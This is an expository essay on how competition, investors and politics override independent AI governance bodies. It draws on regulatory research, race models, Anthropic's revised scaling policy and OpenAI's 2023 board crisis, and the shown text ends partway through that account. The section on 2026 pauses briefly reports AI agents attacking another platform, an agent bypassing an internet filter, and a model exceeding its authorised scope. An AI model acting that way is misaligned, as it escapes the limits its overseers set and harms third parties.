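# How Commercial, Political and Donor Pressure Weakens Independent AI Governance Bodies, and What Can Protect Them

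## What an independent AI governance body is, and what counts as overriding one

An AI governance body is a board, committee, trust, agency or organisation whose task is to review, constrain or publicly judge the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments and nonprofits have all set up such bodies and usually describe them as independent, since a check is of little use if the people under review can disable it. But each body depends on others for its members, money and powers, and those others are also under pressure. Companies have competitors and investors, governments face elections and budget rounds, and nonprofits have to keep their funders. Much of what scholars know about how such pressures weaken oversight comes from research in economics and political science on firms and public regulators, which began long before AI was a concern.

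Inside a company, the governance body is often a board committee. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee that can order a halt to a release, but Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) points out that the committee's decisions are not public. A government may set up an institute. British ministers created the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 to test the most capable models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the institute has no statutory basis and cannot compel a company to give it access. The body can also be a nonprofit, such as METR, which tests models and has compared AI companies' own safety policies. According to Rost, METR found no common threshold in them for what makes a capability dangerous.

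Classifying the bodies by who runs them is convenient, but some don't fit neatly into one category. Meta founded the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content on its platforms, and is the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. In the Just Security article, a founding member of the Board maintains that the funding has not compromised its independence, an informed opinion from someone with a stake in the question. Nonprofits can be just as hard to classify. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that company money makes a monitoring organisation indirectly dependent on the company even when it arrives through an intermediary foundation.

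Fewer bodies also have a legal duty to police AI than the number of AI institutes suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 governance actors, of which nine were dedicated AI regulators. Six of the twenty jurisdictions name a monitor independent of the party it regulates. In all six, the monitor is a body that already existed for another purpose, such as a court or a market surveillance authority, rather than an AI institute. The institutes have a mandate to measure and advise, so most of them make no binding judgements that anyone could overturn. Pressure can instead deprive them of access, money or the freedom to publish.

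### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection a body has on paper, in a statute, charter, contract or trust deed. Actual independence is its ability to reach and enforce a judgement that its creators, funders or political superiors dislike. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) divide actual independence into two components, a regulator's formation of its own preferences and its ability to act on them without outside constraint. A body can lose either component while keeping the other.

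Two economists drew a similar line inside organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior can always overrule. She does so when she knows enough to pick her own favourite. When she does not, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind pick of her own would probably turn out worse. Write E for the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and e for the chance that the subordinate does. Her expected payoff is

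E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of finding out)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, and their probability is (1 − E)·e.

Suppose the superior is a safety committee and the subordinates are the company's managers. If the committee fully understands one release in five and the managers understand nine in ten, the managers' own choice goes through 72 per cent of the time, although the committee could lawfully have stopped every one of those releases. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency raise this figure, since a superior with many files or little time investigates less.

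In the model, managers also have a reason to keep quiet. Briefing the committee makes it more likely to decide for itself, which benefits managers only if they expect its choice to suit them better than their chance of getting their own way. When the two sides want very different things, managers do better to say nothing. Strengthening a committee's power to block without also giving it a right to information can therefore leave it knowing less than before.

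Aghion and Tirole's main model assumes that the superior does not expect to lose by approving a project, so it is sensible for her to approve without information. That assumption fits safety badly. In a footnote, they consider the case where one of the projects would do her real harm. Even a superior who knows nothing can then refuse everything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A veto over releases has much the same purpose. It works only if the committee can verify the evidence, and Rost gives reason to doubt that it can, because tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

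Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, examined how far protection on paper carries over into practice by tracing the tenure of 321 chief executives at 87 regulatory agencies in Western Europe. Their measure of actual independence combined how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government with how fast chief executives turned over in general. They concluded that formal independence is an important determinant of actual independence, and that the rule of law and the number of veto players (actors whose agreement a government needs before it can act) also matter.

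Gilardi and Maggetti looked more closely at 16 regulators and concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's seemed less so. This result conflicts less with the larger study than it appears to, because the slope linking formal independence to practice across the 16 agencies is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with both no relation and a one-for-one relation. The larger sample is better evidence for an average effect, while the smaller one illustrates that the average is a poor guide to any single agency. Neither sample includes a company committee or a nonprofit, so the findings apply to most AI bodies only by analogy.

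An oversight body with no recorded defeats is not necessarily independent, a difficulty that affects both kinds of study and will recur with AI. A chief executive who stays for many years may be independent, or may never have annoyed anyone. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 who served twelve years or more and found little sign of subservience, but they had biographies to consult. Similarly, Aghion and Tirole point out that counting the times a superior overrules a subordinate misses every proposal the subordinate dropped because he knew it would fail.

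### Five routes of override

A body is overridden when those it is meant to check, or those it depends on, defeat its judgement or remove its power to act on that judgement. The table shows the five main ways this can happen, with invented examples. The last column lists the formal protections from Gilardi and Maggetti's list that are relevant to each.

| Route | Invented example | Formal protections that bear on it |
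|---|---|---|
| Replacing the members | A chief executive gets three directors to resign the week after they delay a product. | Length of term, rules on appointment and dismissal, renewability |
| Rewriting the mandate | A minister tells an institute that has criticised hiring software to study only cyberattacks. | The body's powers to make rules, monitor and impose sanctions |
| Withholding money, staff or information | A funder leaves an evaluator's grant unsigned until a critical report is out of the news. | Source of the budget, control over staff |
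| Deciding without the body | A company ships a model on Friday and sends the review committee the file on Monday. | Conditions on which others may overturn its decisions |
| Abolishing it | A parliament closes an AI inspectorate through a late amendment to a budget bill. | None |

The list has no item on abolition and none directly about a right to demand information. It was designed for statutory regulators, which usually only a legislature can close and which often have powers to investigate. A board committee or a grant-funded evaluator may lack that protection or those powers, so a score based on these items would overstate its independence.

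Open dismissal is uncommon. Hanretty and Koop found few clear-cut dismissals among European regulators and somewhat more resignations for political reasons. In by far the largest group of cases, the government declined to reappoint someone whose term had ended. Quieter methods like these leave less to object to. They can also overlap, as when a director resigns because next year's budget has been eliminated.

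People can override a governance body without meaning to weaken it. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, describes companies where ethical review formally exists but has little effect on decisions, because development cycles leave no time for it, because reviewers can only advise, or because responsibility is scattered across legal, policy, security and product teams. He compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents and public reports, so the study can describe a pattern but cannot establish how much of it competition caused. If managers cut a review from six weeks to three days to match a rival's launch, and the reviewers' objection comes too late to affect the launch, the managers have overridden the body by deciding without it.

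### Capture and plain failure

Regulatory capture is the older and better-known worry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). For AI bodies, a looser definition is more useful, covering any body that comes to share or serve the interests of those it oversees. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may start to see things its way even if the company doesn't try to persuade them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise describes capture as regulation's tendency to drift over time towards the preferences of concentrated industry groups.

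In Gilardi and Maggetti's terms, capture distorts a body's preferences, while override blocks its actions. Outsiders have no need to override a body they have captured, because it already favours what they want. An override usually leaves visible evidence, such as a dismissal, a cancelled grant or a launch that went ahead over an objection. Capture is harder to detect because it produces a long run of agreement, which looks the same from outside as honest agreement. Moss and Carpenter also hold that capture is neither absolute nor one-dimensional, so a committee might be captured on privacy and overridden on security in the same year.

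If a committee has competent members, enough time and the full test results, and still approves a dangerous release, it has done its job badly, but nobody has overridden it. Frimpong distinguishes governance failure, where mechanisms are ineffective or poorly designed, from cases in which an established mechanism loses influence. In practice the two are easy to confuse, because a body that lacks staff, money or information makes mistakes that look like incompetence. It helps to find out whether someone who controlled those resources refused a request that would have prevented the mistake.

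### Telling override from legitimate correction

All five routes have legitimate uses, because directors can be lazy, mandates go out of date, and some agencies should close. Such a change is a correction rather than an override if it is made openly, by someone entitled to make it, and for reasons that bear on the body's task, and if people can contest it with some prospect of altering the result. Failure to meet any of these four conditions is a reason to suspect an override, and failure to meet several is a strong reason.

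Nobody has validated the test as a measure, but its parts draw on political theory that Rost summarises. Bovens's account of accountability has three conditions: others can observe what an actor does, a competent forum can make the actor justify it, and that forum can impose consequences. In Pettit's account, domination depends on whether someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and a practical ability to challenge decisions protects people from it.

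The third question is the hardest to apply, because people can disagree about what a body's task is. Writing about capture in ProMarket, Carpenter concedes that the public interest is similarly hard to define and suggests looking for it in the statutes that legislators have passed. A governance body's task can likewise be found in its founding statute, charter or grant agreement. A reason bears on the task if someone could credibly state it in that document's terms.

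A newly elected government that campaigned on abolishing an agency has been fully open about its aim. Whether it is entitled to act depends on how the agency was created. A minister can close an agency that a minister created, but if a statute created it, the government must repeal the statute, and a minister who merely empties the offices fails the test. The main dispute is over reasons. Supporters of abolition will say that voters may decide a task is not worth doing at all, and that no reason could be more relevant. Opponents will reply that governments often grant independence, as Gilardi and Maggetti explain, precisely so that a change of government does not change the policy. That is a reason against abolition, but it does not show that a legislature lacks the right to abolish the agency, so repeal after open debate is a correction, even when it is a mistake. It is an override if the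 campaign talked of duplication and waste while the actual grievance was a fine on a political ally.

A donor may stop funding poor work unless a contract promises renewal, and poor work is the right kind of reason for stopping. But donors seldom have to explain themselves in public, and a nonprofit that loses a grant can appeal only to other donors. If it has several, it can in effect contest the decision by persuading them, but not if one funder supplies most of its budget. The timing and the written record then matter a great deal. An outside review that found the work weak before the organisation published anything awkward is good evidence of correction, while a sudden loss of confidence a month after a critical report is not.

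Shareholders who remove an incompetent board are using one of the few powers the law leaves them. Aghion and Tirole list the election of directors among the specific matters on which shareholders have formal authority. Whether the removal counts as overriding the board depends on what the directors did. Failing to read the safety reports is incompetence. But directors who read them and delayed a product may have done their job well if their charter gave them that duty, even if the company lost a quarter's growth. Shareholders who remove them for the delay have overridden them, even though the vote is lawful and on the record. The public bears some of the risk but has no vote in either case.

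In a real dispute, the answers can be unclear. After Labour returned to government in Britain in 1997, ministers declined to reappoint Bridgeman, the head of the Office of Fair Trading, which enforced competition law. According to a press report quoted by Hanretty and Koop, some people thought he was not up to the job, while others thought he had lost it for refusing politically inspired demands for inquiries. Ministers were entitled to choose someone else, but the report also describes a whispering campaign against him beforehand. The campaign fails the question about openness and makes it harder to believe that he was replaced for poor performance. Hanretty and Koop note that failing to reappoint someone does not always indicate low independence.

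### The objection from accountability

There is a serious case against protecting independent bodies from being overridden, because a body that nobody can override is unaccountable. Its members may be wrong, idle or partisan, and the people who live with their decisions can do nothing about it. Gilardi and Maggetti, who are not hostile to independent regulators, observe that institutions outside the direct control of elected officials increasingly shape people's lives, with consequences for democratic accountability. Pettit's worry about uncontrolled power applies equally to AI regulators and AI companies. A private trust or a donor-funded watchdog also starts with a weaker claim to authority than an agency that a parliament created.

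A body is actually independent if it can reach and enforce an unwelcome judgement. Its members can still be removed for neglect, audited and required to give reasons. Correcting a body is different from overriding it, so defending independence does not mean defending a body that nobody can correct. A structural safeguard is a rule on appointment, removal, money, information or amendment that makes an override slower, more difficult or more visible, though not necessarily impossible.

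Aghion and Tirole call this kind of arrangement contingent delegation. A superior hands over a decision but can take it back at some loss to herself, as a legislature can remove a president by impeachment. She will do so only when she would lose more by leaving the decision alone. This deters good and bad interventions alike, so a rule that protects a brave committee for two years protects a useless one for just as long. Because the superior weighs one loss against the other, a safeguard that holds in ordinary disputes may fail in the largest ones, when a company's survival or a government's main promise is at stake.

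## How competition and investors weaken oversight inside AI companies

Most serious disputes about safety inside a company are also disputes about delay. A committee imposes a cost whenever it holds back a product. That cost grows with the company's revenue, because more sales depend on the release, and with the speed of its rivals, because customers who won't wait can buy elsewhere. The penalty for overriding the committee does not grow at the same rate. As the company succeeds, its managers therefore have more to gain from overriding the committee, and a check that worked in a small laboratory may fail once the laboratory becomes a large company. The argument applies even to managers who care about safety, but its strength depends on how much a delay costs and what counts as a penalty.

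### The price of a delay

Suppose a safety committee wants two more months of tests at a company with annual revenue of $6 billion. The company takes in $1 billion in two months. If the delay puts a tenth of that at risk, the company could lose about $100 million. At a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the same delay would put about $1.2 billion at risk.

These figures are illustrative, and the tenth is a guess. The company would lose very little if nobody else sold a comparable product, because most buyers would wait, but it might lose far more than a tenth if three rivals were about to launch. A delay can also save the company money if it lets a committee stop a model from leaking customers' data.

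By comparison with these sums, the maximum civil penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025 and that it classifies frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million as large.

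| Annual revenue (illustrative) | Revenue in two months | A tenth of that | Multiple of the maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $83 million | $8.3 million | 8 |
| $6 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100 |
| $70 billion | $11.7 billion | $1.2 billion | about 1,170 |

The comparison makes the law look stronger than it is, because overruling a safety committee is not itself a violation. Morrison Foerster lists four violations: failing to publish or submit required documents, making prohibited statements, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. An override would break the law only if the company had promised in its framework to respect the committee's decision.

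Legislators chose a low, flat penalty for SB 53, cutting the maximum from $10 million to $1 million as the bill went through, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used in training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts them at up to 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If a training run used $1 billion of computing power, again an invented figure, a first violation could have cost the company $100 million. Because that penalty would have risen with spending on training, the gap in the table results from how SB 53 was written, and other legislatures need not copy it.

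Besides fines, a company risks losing staff, losing customers' trust and having to pay damages, and a large company has more to lose in each of these ways than a small one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies on such effects. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if outsiders know what happened. They will hear about a sacked committee but probably not about a shortened review, so these penalties mostly encourage companies to override their committees quietly.

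Investors add to the cost of delay because they are paying for future growth as well as present sales. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, then filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. If news of a delay made investors mark the company down by 1 per cent, the loss would be $3.8 billion at the first valuation and almost $10 billion at the second, several times the lost revenue in the table. Managers preparing to sell shares can work this out themselves, so investors would not have to ask them to avoid delays. Investors can also exert strong pressure directly, as they did in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. But some investors expect to own the company in ten years and would also lose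 money in a disaster, so they may want a committee strong enough to prevent one.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry alone could lead reasonable people to take fewer precautions. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

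A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

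Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing, so it expects to gain ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

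s = μ / (e·n)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so three more competitors raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams can afford to be completely safe, while five still run a risk of 60 per cent.

When every team can see how capable the others are, the leader's choice of safety level depends partly on its advantage over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to lower its own to just under s − Δ to overtake, and its expected gain from doing so is roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. At e = 1, the risk of disaster is 60 per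 cent when the leader's advantage is 0.4 and 90 per cent when it is 0.1.

More competitors can make the race less dangerous when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a crowded field. With e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent when μ is 5, but raises it from 56 to 72 per cent when μ is 1. Which case resembles the AI industry depends on whether skill or haste decides who wins, and that cannot be determined from the model.

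In the model, each team is also a single decision-maker, with no oversight committee, investors or regulator. There is one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release products several times a year and share the market. Precautions only slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters proposed adding a government regulator and pointed out that a team may need some safety for its system to work at all. Armstrong and colleagues mention other refinements they left out, such as different levels of enmity between different teams.

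A safety committee can be added to the model as a minimum value of s. A team whose minimum is higher than the level its rivals choose will win less often than they do. The more the team cares about winning, the more reason it has to lower the minimum or make it depend on what its rivals do.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic made its minimum safety standards depend on what its competitors do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the earlier policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0,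 effective from 24 February, dropped that commitment.

The pledge that remains depends on what competitors do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, it will also delay until its precautions match theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a comparable or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The first of these promises resembles the race model with a visible runner-up, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

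Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy states that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the commitment because of competition it expected, before the commitment had required it to pause.

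Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the new version. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The post cites a report by RAND, a research institute, that calls the most demanding standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add a reason that concerns oversight directly. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold have a motive to find that it has not if crossing it would trigger a pause.

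Critics replied that a commitment means little if the company drops it once it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi accuses Anthropic of essentially replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, and notes that it had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it.

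The old policy was looser than those employees suggested. Williams and Freund point out that its earlier versions had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In their view, the company used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it is clearly ahead. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that some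 of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use it as an excuse.

Competition is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic dropping its core safety pledge, because the company gave it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The article also reports that the US defence secretary put pressure on Anthropic that week, giving it until Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models or risk losing a government contract. That dispute was about what customers may do with the models, whereas the pledge was about when to build and release them. The rewrite was also probably under way before the ultimatum, because Chris Painter of the evaluator METR had reviewed an early draft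 of the policy, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

The evidence that investors were responsible is weaker. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had the pledge when it was worth about $4 billion and dropped it when it was worth $380 billion, but explicitly does not claim that one caused the other. The models also became more capable over the same period, which brought the company closer to needing the costly safeguards and would have made the pledge harder to keep at any valuation.

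Blaming rivals for a decision is more flattering to a company than saying it wanted the revenue. Anthropic's argument also depends on its being more careful than its competitors. In the simplest version of the race model, where all teams are alike, a team that drops out makes everyone safer because fewer competitors remain. With five teams and μ and e both at 1, one departure lowers the risk from 80 to 75 per cent. Dropping out makes the world less safe only if the team that stops would have taken better precautions than those that continue, which outsiders cannot easily check.

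The change also affects what Anthropic's internal bodies can do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board, must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. A director who wanted to stop a release can no longer point to a general promise to pause. Later revisions restored a little of this protection. According to Anthropic's version log, an April revision made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and another let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

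The rewrite meets the four conditions for a legitimate correction fairly well. Anthropic made the change openly and gave reasons related to the policy's purpose, and the policy's rules let the board approve changes after consulting the trust. The rewrite is weakest on contestability, because people who had relied on the pledge, including some who say they took it as a promise, could object but not change the result.

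### Three bodies that lost

Earlier cases are mixed on how often commercial pressure is to blame. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and closed it little more than a week later. Its members included the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against James over her views on transgender people and immigrants. The dispute was about who should sit on the council, and there is no sign that a rival, an investor or a delayed product played a part. The council had also made no decisions for Google to overrule, so its closure is a doubtful example of an override.

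Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, is a clearer example. In spring 2022 its ethics board voted eight to four against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. In June, soon after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board about this plan. Nine board members resigned, and Axon then paused the project.

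Axon's management probably wanted the drones and decided without the board. It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive, since Axon stood to gain a new product, but its chief executive presented the drones as an answer to school shootings, and nothing on the public record shows that a competitor was about to launch one or that an investor had asked for it. The board eventually got a delay, but only by resigning, which drew public attention to the override that its vote had not.

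The evidence that competition played a part is stronger at Microsoft, although the oversight body there was weaker because it could warn about products but not block them. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The team had about 30 people at its largest, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had cut it to seven. Among other things, it had warned that an image generator could harm the artists whose styles it imitated. Former members said Microsoft launched the tool without adopting their proposed remedies.

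A Microsoft vice-president told the team at a 2022 meeting about the reorganisation that senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly, according to a recording held by Platformer. Such direct evidence of motive is rare. But the final cut was part of 10,000 layoffs across the company, and Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules. Competition is probably a better explanation for the team's loss of influence in 2022 than for the layoffs of its last seven members.

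### Looking for a pattern

Three cases cannot show that competition usually has this effect, and a study designed to look for a pattern has a similar problem. Frimpong found ethical review losing influence at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but he chose those four because each was a major AI developer with published ethical commitments, heavy exposure to competition, and a documented controversy over governance or ethics. He coded the documents on each company for its ethics structures, their authority over decisions, the competitive pressure on the company, the capacity to raise and act on concerns, and whether ethical influence survived. He accepted a pattern only when several independent sources supported it.

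He points to Google's dismissals of the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and says ethical oversight there was split among so many units that none had much authority. He also cites the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI and its leadership crisis in 2023. Meta's safeguards, he says, often responded to problems after release instead of preventing them.

Frimpong's choice of companies limits what his study can show. All four faced strong competition and had a controversy, so the study has no company under light pressure to compare them with. Competition and controversy would appear together in such a sample even if competition had no effect. Frimpong states other limits himself: he conducted no interviews and did all the coding alone.

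Microsoft is the hardest case for his thesis. He acknowledges that conflict is less visible there, yet counts the company as evidence that even mature systems are at risk. If both open conflict and its absence support the thesis, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. He does not mention the ethics team that Microsoft cut, which would have supported his argument. A better test would follow the same committee through quiet and competitive periods, or compare companies facing different levels of competition, and it would need internal records of what reviewers asked for and what they got.

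### The pauses of 2026

The largest AI companies sometimes hold back despite commercial pressure to avoid delay, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September, it announced a wider pause because an agent had bypassed a filter during a training run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

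Days later, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a WSJ report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

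Management appears to have made all of these decisions. Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in an essay that describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and the RSP leaves such decisions mainly to him and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The decisions of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee ordered the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, advised it, or heard about it afterwards. The people who ran the internal tests clearly influenced these decisions, but managers were willing to act on the results, so this does not show that the testers were independent of them.

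Outside alarm also seems to have mattered, at least at OpenAI, where the summer's pause followed an attack on another company. Such an incident makes lawsuits, new laws and lost customers more likely if a company goes ahead, and may make going ahead worse for the company than waiting. A company that waits also loses fewer customers when its rivals are slowing down. The pauses are therefore compatible with the argument from competition, although they refute any version in which competition always prevents a successful company from stopping.

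They also conflict with what the companies had been saying. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. By the end of November, Anthropic was holding back releases even though no law required it to. This is a smaller step than stopping development, which Amodei still calls infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation that would set speed limits for everyone. Until such a law exists, the managers who held back releases can resume them when they judge that the danger has passed or that a rival is getting too far ahead. An independent committee would show its strength by continuing to hold back a model after managers had decided to release it, and no committee is publicly known to have done that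 in 2026.

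## OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2015 to 2026

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had about as much formal power over a leading AI company as any governance body is likely to get. It controlled the whole business and could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote on its membership. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within five days. Investors' money was at stake then and again in 2025, when the nonprofit gave up part of its control. The second time, two state attorneys general could object, and the nonprofit kept more control than OpenAI had planned.

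### A charity that needed investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholder could sue its directors for neglecting profit. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

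The founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced pledges of $1 billion, but by OpenAI's own account donors gave only about $130 million. Training larger models cost far more, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could offer stakes to investors and staff. It capped their returns and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The earliest backers could receive up to 100 times their investment.

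The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its duty to the mission came before investors' interests. OpenAI advised investors in writing to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

These rules dealt with directors' motives and the division of profits, but not with the company's need for cash and computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and a reported $10 billion more in 2023. It had no seat on the board, but it supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, and it had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

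### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

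Over the weekend investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and senior executives, including Murati, sided with him. The staff also had a lot of money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put a planned share sale in doubt. They had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation in a sale earlier that year.

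Talks failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

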